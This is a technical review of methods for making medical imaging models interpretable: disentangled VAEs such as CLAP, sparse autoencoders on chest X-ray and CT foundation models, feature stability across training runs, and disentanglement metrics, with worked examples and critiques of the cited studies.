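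$$\rho = \sum_i \sqrt{\|B_i\|^2 + \|C_i\|^2}$$

Suppose one variable has a decoder weight of 3 and no classifier weight, and another has a classifier weight of 4 and no decoder weight. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If a single variable has both weights, the penalty is only $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The penalty therefore favors features that both change the image and affect the prediction. When Taeb and colleagues removed it, the model used some variables for generating the image and others for predicting, so a traversal would show nothing about the features behind the diagnosis.

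### The theorem and its gaps

Taeb and colleagues prove that CLAP finds the true core features under two assumptions:

1. The function that turns features into images is continuous and one-to-one, so different features never give the same image. There are also two label groups between which the variance of every core feature changes, each by a different factor. (It is enough if every pair of core features meets this condition for some two groups.)
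2. The best possible classifier based on the core features is one of the simple classifiers that CLAP can use.

The theorem assumes that the data follow the model without noise, that the number of images is unlimited, and that CLAP has at least as many latent variables as there are real factors. Under these assumptions, the core features are identifiable, meaning that the learned ones equal the true ones up to order and scale. CLAP also uses the correct number of core features, and they predict the labels as well as the whole image could. A separate argument extends identifiability to noisy images.

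The two assumptions conflict if the simple classifier is linear, as it was in all the experiments. In the example with variances of 2 and 3, if sick and healthy patients have the same averages, the log-odds of disease are

$$\text{constant} + \frac{a^2}{4} + \frac{b^2}{3}$$

Unusually small hearts are as suspicious here as unusually large ones, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can express that. Differences in the averages would add linear terms but wouldn't remove the squared terms. The first assumption requires the variances to differ, so a linear classifier is never the best under CLAP's model of the data. A classifier that added up a separate curve for each feature would avoid the conflict and still be fairly easy to read.

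One step of the proof also fails because it relies on the false claim that a continuous one-to-one function can turn normal distributions into normal distributions only if it is linear. For example, the healthy patients could form a round cloud of points, with $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other. Rotating each point around the center by an angle that grows with its distance from the center would leave the distribution unchanged, but this function is not linear.

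Adding the sick group rules out this twist, because the cloud of sick patients isn't round, but a similar twist remains. Along any ellipse on which $a^2/4+b^2/3$ is constant, the ratio of sick to healthy patients is constant too. A function can slide the points along these ellipses without changing the healthy cloud, and the sick cloud then stays the same too. The new features mix heart and lung size but are independent and normal in both groups, so two groups are not enough to identify the original pair.

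More groups make such twists harder, because each additional group adds a set of curves that the points must stay on. An earlier theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues requires at least twice as many label values as latent variables, a condition that Taeb and colleagues believed they had relaxed. Fourteen yes-or-no labels give thousands of possible combinations, so the gap is probably less important for ChestX-ray14 than for a dataset with a single disease. In one of Taeb and colleagues' tests, CLAP separated the features less well when it learned from one label instead of four.

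### Tests on artificial labels

Taeb and colleagues first tested CLAP on MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, three standard image collections of simple objects with known factors. They invented labels that depended on some of the factors. In MPI3D, for instance, one label marked every cone and pyramid, and another marked large objects that were green, red or blue. CLAP predicted the labels with accuracy above 0.99 on all three collections, and its traversals changed one relevant factor at a time, such as an object's size, shape or color. It gave the spare core variables negligible weights.

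A version trained only for prediction also predicted the labels well, but a single traversal changed several factors together. This is the same failure as with $u$ and $v$, and it supports the idea that the concept-learning part separates the factors.

These tests are also encouraging because the data violate the theorem's assumptions. Shape is not normally distributed, and the invented labels make some factors depend on each other. Among MPI3D cones with neither of the two labels that involve size, small ones are never white and large ones are never blue, so color and size are far from independent within that group. CLAP still separated color from size. The method may therefore work under wider conditions than the theorem covers, although the clean, simple images might also have helped.

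### CLAP on chest X-rays

To test CLAP on medical images, Taeb and colleagues trained it on ChestX-ray14 with its fourteen disease labels. They compared it with CCVAE, an earlier classifier based on a VAE. One of CLAP's traversals changed the heart and another changed the lungs. The researchers named them "heart shape" and "lung shape". In CCVAE's traversals, the heart and lungs changed together.

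The evidence for this difference is a set of example images that people judged by eye. The researchers also chose CLAP's settings by looking at traversals on the training images and keeping the settings whose traversals looked best. This is a legitimate use of the training set, but it means the traversals look tidy partly because they were selected for it. The paper reports no test of whether several radiologists would independently choose the same names, and no comparison of "heart shape" with a measured heart width.

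CLAP also shows how much each feature contributes to a diagnosis. "Lung shape" had a larger weight for infiltration than for atelectasis, which Taeb and colleagues consider natural because infiltration is a disease of the lungs. The opposite order seems more natural anatomically, because atelectasis can shrink the lung, while infiltration makes part of it paler and needn't change its outline. The larger weight for infiltration may mean that the variable also changes with the paleness of the lungs, in which case "lung shape" is the wrong name, or that patients with infiltrates tend to take shallower breaths. The traversal can't distinguish these explanations.

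CLAP's images were only 64 by 64 pixels. If a film covers about 40 cm, each pixel covers about 6 mm, and the extra centimeter of heart width that raises a cardiothoracic ratio from 0.50 to 0.54 spans less than two pixels. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) compares image sizes from 224 to 1,024 pixels across and recommends 512 for adults. In its tests, higher resolution helped most with abnormalities that are small or defined by a fine boundary, and made little difference for large structures. CLAP's images were therefore probably adequate for the rough outline of the heart and lungs, but a feature for small nodules would have been almost impossible to learn.

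### Is an accuracy of 0.903 good?

CLAP's accuracy on the X-rays was 0.903, and CCVAE's was 0.898. Taeb and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference and don't state how they averaged accuracy over the fourteen labels. Accuracy here probably means the share of all yes-or-no answers that were right.

On that reading the figure is poor. The label counts that Wang and colleagues published for ChestX-ray14 add up to 80,989 positive labels. With fourteen labels on each of 112,120 images, there are 1,569,680 answers to give, and always answering "no" would be right for

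$$1 - \frac{80{,}989}{1{,}569{,}680} \approx 0.948$$

CLAP's score comes from the official test set, where patients are sicker than in the collection as a whole. According to *Efficient Thorax Disease Classification and Localization Using DCNN and Chest X-ray Images*, 15,684 of the 25,596 test images (61%) have at least one finding, compared with 42% of the training images. If the abnormal test images carry 1.57 labels on average, as abnormal images do in the whole collection, always answering "no" would score about 0.93 on the test set. That score would drop to 0.903 if they averaged about 2.2 labels.

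The comparison would change if the accuracy were averaged differently. If an image counted as right only when all fourteen answers were right, always answering "no" would score 0.39 on the test set, and 0.903 would be an astonishing result for labels this noisy. The paper shows feature weights for only two conditions, atelectasis and infiltration. If the accuracy covered just those two, always answering "no" would score 0.86 on the whole collection, and CLAP would be somewhat better.

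CLAP may still rank patients usefully, and an AUROC for each disease would have shown whether it does. Without one, the X-ray experiment supports the claim that CLAP's features look more separate than CCVAE's, but offers little evidence that they are predictive.

### Do hearts, lungs and scanners fit the model?

Large people have large hearts and lungs, so the two sizes are correlated among patients with the same diagnosis, whereas CLAP assumes that they are not. Taeb and colleagues count the patient's build as a style feature, but this doesn't help, because style features are supposed to be independent of core features and build affects the width of the heart. Differences in how deeply patients breathe in add a negative correlation.

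In the two-feature example, suppose heart and lung size each have variance 1 in healthy patients, with a correlation of 0.5. The mixtures $u$ and $v$ then have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 and a covariance of zero. If heart and lung size also have equal variances in sick patients, $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated in sick patients too. A method that looks for independent features would return $u$ (overall size) and $v$ (the size of the lungs relative to the heart).

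A radiologist might still find $v$ more useful than either size alone, since the cardiothoracic ratio also compares the heart with its surroundings. But a feature can be identifiable without clinicians already having a name for it. A successful fit also doesn't confirm that the original features were independent, because with two groups, some pair of linear mixtures is always uncorrelated in both.

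The assumption about style is more worrying. CLAP treats the scanner as unrelated to disease, but the sickest patients get portable X-rays, and departments of the same hospital may use different scanners. CLAP's model distinguishes core features from style only by whether their distribution changes with the label. Portable views are more common among the sickest patients, so CLAP would tend to classify the view as core and use it to predict disease. The portable view also magnifies the heart, so a feature named "heart shape" could partly measure where the X-ray was taken.

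A poster by Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions*, lists this problem, dependence between style features and labels, as work in progress. A shortcut of this kind might still be visible, because traversing the feature would also change other signs of a portable film, such as the position of the shoulders.

### Other ways to choose the features

If images alone can't determine the features, a method needs more information or assumptions. CLAP uses changes in variance between label groups. Other researchers have tried lung outlines, records of patient identity, or a different prior.

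In *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs* (2023), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues changed the prior to a Dirichlet distribution. The model's 1,024 latent variables are positive and add up to one, and the prior favors codes in which most of them are close to zero. This is meant to make each X-ray use a few specialized features rather than a little of every feature, which is also the aim of sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained the model on CheXpert images together with four linear classifiers, for "no finding", lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

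They then compared the Dirichlet model with a VAE that had the usual normal prior. For each test image, they picked the latent variable with the most influence on the correct prediction and varied it. For pleural effusion, this mainly changed the lowest part of the lungs, where fluid collects, in the Dirichlet model's images. In the ordinary VAE's images, it changed the shoulders, collarbones and lung width all at once. Varying the Dirichlet model's variables also exposed some shortcuts, by changing the lettering on the film, the position of the shoulders or a device unrelated to the predicted class.

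The two models predicted almost equally well. The AUROC for effusion was 0.75 with the Dirichlet prior and 0.74 without it, and the largest gap, for support devices, was 0.78 against 0.76, about the size of the variation between runs. The gain from the Dirichlet prior is therefore in the traversals, which the researchers again judged by eye. They chose a latent variable separately for each image and skipped images with more than one label, so the result isn't a fixed list of features that a clinician could learn. The numbers in a Dirichlet code also add up to one, so raising one means lowering others, and nobody can vary a single feature alone.

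The *Lung Swapping Autoencoder* of Zhou, Bae and colleagues (2022) divides the code into two parts, one for the structure of the chest and one for the texture of the lungs. It relies on the observation that COVID-19 changes the lung tissue but leaves the anatomy mostly unchanged. During training, the program combines the structure code of one patient with the texture code of another, and the decoder draws a hybrid X-ray. One training signal pushes patches inside the hybrid's lungs to resemble the second patient's lungs, and another pushes everything outside the lungs to match the first patient's X-ray.

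Both signals require an outline of the lungs, which a separate segmentation network supplies. These outlines break the tie by marking where texture counts. After pretraining on ChestX-ray14, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the texture encoder to predict which COVID-19 patients would need a ventilator. It made 13% fewer errors than a standard network, although the main dataset had only 340 images, 60 of them for testing.

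A clinician can understand "structure" and "texture", but each is a block of numbers that have no individual names. The clinician could learn that the texture of the lungs suggested a poor outcome, but not whether the sign was consolidation, scarring or fluid. Fine-tuning may also weaken the separation between structure and texture, because the encoder then learns from the outcome alone and could start to pick up the shape of the lungs again.

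Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, address the problem CLAP leaves open, where the view or the patient's background is related to the disease. They group the X-rays by sex, race or view. Training brings together the features of images from different groups that show the same disease, so that a portable and a standing X-ray of an enlarged heart get nearly the same code. Another term in the training objective keeps the features spread out, because otherwise the program could bring them together by giving every image the same code.

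The method worked best for cardiomegaly. A ResNet trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.857 with ordinary training, 0.900 with grouping by view and 0.912 with grouping by sex. For pleural effusion, the corresponding AUROCs were essentially unchanged at 0.941, 0.938 and 0.943. Part of the gain for cardiomegaly may come from sampling, because grouped training draws diseases and groups evenly and ordinary training apparently does not.

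Rasal and colleagues also claim that their features are identifiable. As evidence, they trained each network from five random starts and found correlations of about 0.99 between the resulting features. This is much more consistent than what Locatello and colleagues found for VAEs, but all five runs could have learned the same shortcut. The method can remove only shortcuts that somebody recorded, such as the view, so it would miss an unrecorded difference between two scanners. The researchers also did not try to name any of the features, so a clinician would have no way to tell what they mean.

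## Extracting readable features from large pretrained models

A foundation model has already learned to encode images, whereas a variational autoencoder has to learn this from scratch. Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, turns each film into 768 numbers, and a developer can train a small classifier on them. As in a ResNet, none of the numbers has a name. Researchers can leave the network unchanged and try to convert the numbers into readable features.

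Researchers usually explain the unreadable numbers by superposition, which means that a network represents far more features than it has numbers. Superposition works only if each film shows few of those features, so that they rarely interfere with each other.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a code

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a code $x$ in three steps:

1. **Expand.** The encoder turns the code into a much longer list of activations, one for each feature.
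2. **Keep the strongest few.** It sets all but the $k$ largest activations to zero.
3. **Reconstruct.** Each feature has a direction in the original code. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results.

In symbols,

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b$$

Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Some versions penalize the sum of the activations instead of fixing $k$, and this penalty also pushes most activations to zero.

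Suppose a network's code has only two numbers but represents three features. Fluid at the lung base has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a pacemaker has (0.8, −0.6), and an enlarged heart has (−1, 0). A film with fluid of strength 5 and a pacemaker of strength 10 gets the code

$$5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 10\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (11,\ -2)$$

Neither number corresponds to fluid or the pacemaker alone. Fluid raises the second number, but the pacemaker lowers it more, so it is negative here. If the encoder multiplies the code by each direction, it gets 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5 for fluid, 0.8 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 10 for the pacemaker and −11 for the heart. If it then keeps the two largest values, it recovers both findings at the right strength, and the decoder rebuilds (11, −2) exactly.

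The method is less accurate when overlapping features occur together. When an X-ray shows both fluid and an enlarged heart, each with strength 5, the code is (−2, 4), and this encoder gives each an activation of only 2. A code with hundreds of numbers can hold thousands of directions that barely overlap, so these errors should be smaller.

Keeping only a few activations also helps avoid the mixtures that make a variational autoencoder's features ambiguous. Suppose a list replaced separate features for fluid and pacemaker with "fluid plus pacemaker" and "fluid minus pacemaker". It could still rebuild every code, but it would need two active features instead of one for a patient who has only a pacemaker. This argument depends on the findings often occurring apart. If every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a single feature for both would use the fewest active features.

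### Naming features from written reports

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) used this method to write chest X-ray reports. Its system, SAE-Rad, expands Rad-DINO's 768 numbers into 49,152 features. About 14 are active on an average film, and together they reproduce 84% of the variation in the original 768 numbers.

At this stage a feature has only a number, such as 162. To name it, Abdulaal and colleagues took the reports for the ten training films on which it was most active and asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to identify what the reports had in common.

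The resulting feature names can be imprecise. In the paper's own example, the language model named a feature an enlarged heart in conjunction with aortic abnormalities, which fits only half of the ten reports behind it. According to the model's notes, eight reports mentioned an enlarged heart (it counted seven), five mentioned an abnormal aorta, and two mentioned neither. This may be partly because the model was instructed to join elements with "and" and avoid "or".

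For a new film, SAE-Rad collects the names of the active features, and the language model combines them into a report. On 3,403 test films, Abdulaal and colleagues scored the reports with RadFact, which uses a language model to check each sentence against the radiologist's report. SAE-Rad scored 37.2 out of 100. CheXagent, a larger report-writing model, scored 36.9, and copying the report of the most similar training film scored 30.0. MAIRA-2, which Microsoft trained specifically to write such reports, scored 50.4. The features therefore capture much, but not all, of the clinical content.

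One radiologist also reviewed 30 reports on ten films without knowing which system had written them. The radiologist changed or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences and 52 of CheXagent's 62. Three of SAE-Rad's errors were clinically significant, compared with eight of CheXagent's. Ten films are too few to rank the systems, and the radiologist judged the finished reports, not the names of the features.

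Abdulaal and colleagues call their approach "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder, which seems too strong. The feature names come from reports that omit many visible findings, and a language model then rewrites them as prose. The most direct evidence is a demonstration with two features, "pacemaker" and "cardiomegaly". When the researchers changed either feature and had an image generator redraw the film, the expected part of the image changed. But they chose those two features by looking through the films that activated them most.

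### How many features have a usable name

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur et al., 2025) tested nearly all the features of a sparse autoencoder to measure how common good ones are. The autoencoder had 16,384 features and was trained on the internal activations of MAIRA-2. GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples. A language model then received the name and up to 200 new examples, about half of which activated the feature, and had to identify the ones that did.

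Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The feature named "Chest tube placement or removal" scored 0.96. A feature for the word "however" in reports scored 0.93, so an easily named feature can describe writing style instead of the patient. Seventeen features shared the same vague name about comparing current and earlier images. The method may undercount readable features, because GPT-4o was given only text and could not have named a visual pattern that the reports never mention.

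Bouzid and colleagues also strengthened some of the best-named features inside MAIRA-2 and compared the reports before and after. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of the reports changed solely in the intended way. Strengthening a feature named for notifying doctors by telephone added a mention of a collapsed lung to one report. A name that correctly predicts when a feature is active may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

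Developers can also select features by their effect on the model's output, ignoring the features' names. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) switched off one candidate feature at a time in chest X-ray report models and counted the errors in the resulting reports. Suppressing the harmful features and amplifying the helpful ones then raised a combined quality score by 1.7 to 4.2 points out of 100 in three models. The helpful features overlapped strongly between models, but the harmful ones were specific to each model. This method improves the reports but doesn't make them easier for a clinician to check.

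### MedSAE and a score for single meanings

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) expands the 512 numbers of MedCLIP's image code into 8,192 features. About 16 features are active on a given film, and 30% are never active. The active features reproduce 98% of the variation in the code. MedCLIP is also the model in which Pedersen and colleagues looked for the chest drain shortcut.

To measure whether a feature has a single meaning, Renzulli and colleagues calculated its correlation $\rho_{ij}$ with each finding labeled in CheXpert, turned the correlations into shares, and computed the entropy of the shares:

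$$p_{ij} = \frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{ik}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

A feature that correlates with only one finding has an entropy of 0, and one that correlates equally with four has an entropy of 2. The average was 2.38 for MedCLIP's original numbers and 2.25 for the sparse features, equivalent to a drop from 5.2 equally weighted findings per feature to 4.8. This is a small improvement, especially as the researchers had picked the version of their autoencoder with the lowest entropy. An entropy of 0 isn't realistic because findings occur together. Even a perfect detector of enlarged hearts would correlate with fluid in the lungs.

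MedGemma, a medical model that takes images and text, then named the features from the films themselves. It also tested each name by sorting films into those that matched it and those that didn't. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct names from the sparse code, but only two from the original code. The sparse code has many more candidates, though, and if the researchers tested every feature, the success rate is just under 0.4% for both codes (21 of about 5,700 features that are ever active, and two of 512). The sparse code still scored better in their plot of all the scores, and accuracy fell when they shuffled the names between features, so the names are not arbitrary.

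Many of the 21 feature names combine several findings. One feature is named "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and another is named "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". A doctor who saw both in an explanation would reasonably ask how they differ.

Images may be harder than text to split into features with a single meaning. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that, in one layer of a general-purpose model, the single-meaning score was 0.492 for image features and 0.869 for language features.

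### From sparse features to a diagnosis

Features of a general-purpose code may not matter for a particular diagnosis. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) therefore based *CXR-LanIC* on a classifier they had trained to predict findings on MIMIC-CXR. They then trained 100 transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders but take one code as input and reconstruct another, here the classifier's internal code. Each transcoder had 15,000 features, and they narrowed the 1.5 million candidates to 5,000 patterns, including 1,500 for the lungs, 800 for the heart and 400 for medical devices.

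A weighted sum of the patterns then predicts each of five findings, such as cardiomegaly or pleural effusion. A penalty on the weights leaves 20 to 50 patterns per finding, few enough for a person to review one by one.

However, the patterns don't yet have names. Tang and colleagues plan to have a language model name them and a radiologist check the explanations for 100 cases. The 88% accuracy they report is for the original classifier, and they give no separate figure for the readable version. A more basic problem is that the transcoders take the radiologist's written report as input along with the film. A pattern may therefore respond to the word "effusion" in the report instead of fluid on the image. In practice, the report also doesn't exist until somebody has read the film.

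### Ten features from CT and MRI

Whole-body scans often lack reports that could supply names for features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested the method on 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They compared the codes of BiomedParse, a model trained on biomedical images, with those of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model.

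They first measured how much a few features could predict. With the full codes, which contain more than a thousand numbers, the AUROC on tasks such as recognizing anatomy was 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. Ten sparse features recovered 87.8% and 82.4% of those values, or AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and would already recover 55%. Counting only the part above guessing, ten features still kept about 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's.

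Wesp and colleagues scored single meanings by looking at the ten slices that activate a feature most:

$$M = C \times S$$

Coherence, $C$, is the average overlap between the organs visible in each pair of slices. If one slice shows the liver, spleen and stomach and another shows the liver, spleen and left kidney, their overlap is 0.5 because they share two of the four organs. Specificity, $S$, is 1 if only one organ appears and 0 if all 121 organs on the list appear equally often. A feature whose ten slices all show the same 11 organs has $C = 1$ and $S = 1 - \log 11/\log 121 = 0.5$, so it scores 0.5.

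The average score of the ten best features reached 0.714 for DINOv3 and 0.394 for BiomedParse, depending on the autoencoder's settings. Features that follow anatomy evidently did not require medical training. But the score depends only on which organs are visible, so a feature for a liver tumor would score no better than one for the liver.

As a control, Wesp and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The sparse autoencoders reproduced 59% to 92% of the variation in this network's code, depending on the settings, compared with 65% to 84% for DINOv3. But the random network's features predicted anatomy with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65.

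Good reconstruction shows that the sparse features preserve the code, but the code itself may not contain anything useful. Even a random network turns similar images into similar numbers, and a sparse autoencoder can learn to rebuild those. The 84% for SAE-Rad and 98% for MedSAE therefore suggest that the rewriting lost little, but they don't measure whether the features are readable.

MedGemma described the 100 features with the highest single-meaning scores in each of two models, DINOv3 and BiomedParse. For each feature, it received five slices that activated the feature strongly, along with details such as the type of scan and the patient's age. A separate run of MedGemma then received the same slices and ranked five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with the 20 expected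 from guessing.

This test is easier than the one Bouzid and colleagues used. The features were the best hundred out of thousands, and random alternatives are often easy to reject because, for example, a slice of the abdomen doesn't look like a knee. The judge also never saw slices on which the feature was inactive, and so could have picked a description such as "abdominal CT" even if the feature was active on only a small fraction of abdominal scans.

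Wesp and colleagues left the random network out of the naming test because its features had no meaning, but it would have been a useful control for that reason. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which automatic naming produced plausible descriptions of features in language models with random weights.

No clinician checked the descriptions, and the scans show normal anatomy. The study therefore supports the claim that sparse features can track organs, but it does not show whether they can track disease.

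### Features that change between training runs

A clinician who learns what feature 162 means would want it to remain after the next software update, but retraining a sparse autoencoder can change its features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In one comparison of autoencoders with 131,000 features each, only 30% of the features appeared in both.

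In a later study, also of a language model, Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 runs on GPT-2, counting two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

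Taken together, the unstable features of one run covered much the same part of the code as those of another. The runs therefore seem to mix the same information in different ways, as variational autoencoders can. Keeping only a few activations limits the possible mixtures but still allows more than one.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied how many features stay active in a small language model. With 64 active features, 64% of all features reappeared in both other runs. That share fell to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. The researchers also predicted stability from a single run, with an AUROC of 0.87. Surprisingly, the best single sign of stability was having many close neighbors rather than being isolated.

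SAE-Rad keeps only about 14 features active, which might make it relatively stable, but the percentages may not apply to it because its code comes from a different kind of network. When developers update the rest of the software, they can avoid the problem by keeping the trained autoencoder fixed. If they replace the foundation model, they have to train and name the features again.

### Patients with disease

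Several members of Wesp's group have since addressed the lack of disease in their scans. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted 343 features from abdominal CT scans and several thousand from the accompanying reports and laboratory tests. They then tested whether each feature was associated with any of 141 diagnoses made one to four years later.

That makes 604,185 combinations, so thousands would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Holland and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of combinations, and 4,463 associations involving 397 features still passed. About half came from the images. The researchers kept the features fixed and tested the associations on other patients. Of the associations, 69% replicated in one group from the original site and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of the associations from images and reports replicated.

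Features for an enlarged spleen and for fluid in the abdomen were among the strongest predictors of liver disease, as a doctor would expect. Nearly half of the image features linked to later disease described something that radiologists had not consistently mentioned in their reports. A fixed list of concepts would rule out this kind of discovery. The replications show that the features are predictive, but they don't test whether the features are named correctly, because a feature with the wrong name predicts just as well.

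Naming features can also help developers find shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit of a pneumothorax classifier whose training data always paired the disease with a chest drain. For each sparse feature, the audit gives a model a row of X-rays with the most active patches highlighted, and the model classifies whether they show a spurious cue, such as a drain, a wire or lettering. Because the highlighting shows where the feature responds, a radiologist could check the same images.

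### Looking for findings that already have labels

A developer who only wants to find known conditions in the code may not need a sparse autoencoder. The developer can instead take films with and without a finding and look for the direction in the code that separates them. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes directions for 17 chest X-ray concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.873 on new data.

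Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* that about ten of the original numbers in a chest CT model's code predicted each finding as well as the whole code did. The original numbers may therefore be less mixed than superposition suggests, although a group of ten is still harder to read than one named feature.

Named findings are also easier for clinicians to check. Radiologists reviewed 200 chest X-rays for *RadPRISM* (2026), a model that learns 19 named concepts from reports. They judged 83% of its yes-or-no answers and 85% of the image regions it highlighted to be correct, but only 55% of its answers about fractures. A similar review of sparse features would show how often radiologists agree with the names that MedGemma or Claude gave them, but it would take more work because someone has to establish what each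 feature means before radiologists can mark it right or wrong.

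## Measuring learned features against ground truth

A feature can accurately be called "lung size" if it changes with the size of the lungs and with nothing else. A traversal or a language model's description can only suggest that it does. To test this, researchers need images with true values, obtained independently of the model, for lung size and for other factors that might affect the feature, such as heart width. More than a dozen scores exist for comparing features with true values, but for X-rays, getting those values is the harder problem.

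### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

One of the most common methods comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They tested it on computer-drawn images of a teapot, for which they knew the exact color and viewing angle. The method has three steps:

1. Run the images through the model and record the latent variables.
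2. For each true factor, train a separate predictor, called a probe, to estimate that factor from all the latent variables together.
3. Record how much each latent variable contributes to each estimate. This is the importance $R_{ij}$ of latent variable $i$ for factor $j$.

If the probe is a weighted sum, a latent variable's importance is the size of its weight. If the probe is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance reflects how often the trees split on that variable.

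*Disentanglement* measures whether a latent variable follows only one factor. With $K$ factors, the score for latent variable $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

A latent variable's score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each variable's total importance, so unused variables don't affect it.

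*Completeness* measures whether a factor is captured by only one latent variable. With $L$ latent variables, the score for factor $j$ is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \tilde P_{ij}\log_L \tilde P_{ij}, \qquad \tilde P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}$$

*Informativeness* measures how well the probe predicts the factor. Eastwood and Williams report it as the prediction error. *DCI-ES*, a later version (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), subtracts the error from 1 so that higher is better. If the factor has a variance of 1 and the error is squared, the result is $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the probe explains.

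### A worked example

Suppose a model has three latent variables and the true factors are lung size and heart width. The probes give these importances:

| | Lung size | Heart width | Disentanglement | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Latent variable 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| Latent variable 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Completeness** | 0.70 | 0.27 | | |

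For latent variable 1, the disentanglement is $1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.53$. The weighted average for the model is 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.55.

Latent variable 1 scores 0.53 because it is split 90 to 10 between lung size and heart width, not evenly. Even a small contribution from a second feature lowers the score sharply. A split of 99 to 1 gives 0.92, and a split of 75 to 25 gives only 0.19. Latent variable 1 could therefore reasonably be called "lung size", although a doctor should know that heart width affects it slightly.

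Latent variable 3 has a perfect score because it is not used to estimate lung size. But it supplies only a fifth of the information used to estimate heart width, so it would be a poor "heart width" feature. The weighting limits its effect on the average, which would be 0.66 without weighting.

According to the completeness scores, lung size is mostly encoded in one latent variable, while heart width is spread over all three. A doctor who reads only latent variable 2 would miss part of the model's information about heart width. Completeness matters for a quantity that a single number can describe, such as heart width, but matters less for something like lung shape, which probably needs several numbers.

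These figures don't measure how well the probes predict, because importances are only shares of a total. A nearly useless probe for heart width could still have shares of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

### What the three scores miss

Disentanglement can be misleadingly high for a code that misses some or all of the factors. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) reports a disentanglement above 0.3 for pure random noise, because a linear probe picked up chance associations. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) constructs a code that captures one of two factors well and the other hardly at all, yet has a disentanglement of 0.957. Informativeness would reveal both problems, so disentanglement means little when a paper reports it alone.

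The opposite error also occurs. Another of Sepliarskaia and colleagues' examples has eleven factors, and each latent variable has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. Most people would consider this code nearly clean, but it scores only 0.6.

The choice of probe also affects the result. On the teapot images, the same variational autoencoder had a disentanglement of 0.67 with a linear probe and 0.86 with a random forest, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same kind of probe. A powerful probe can also give a code a high informativeness score by extracting information that the code contains only in a scrambled form. To address this, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues added a score for ease of use, based on how complex the probe has to be. In their tests, an autoencoder with 10 latent variables was almost as informative as one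 with 500 (0.99 against 1.0), but it scored lower for ease of use (0.72 against 0.93). A clinician can't read a code if only a large network can work out the lung size from it.

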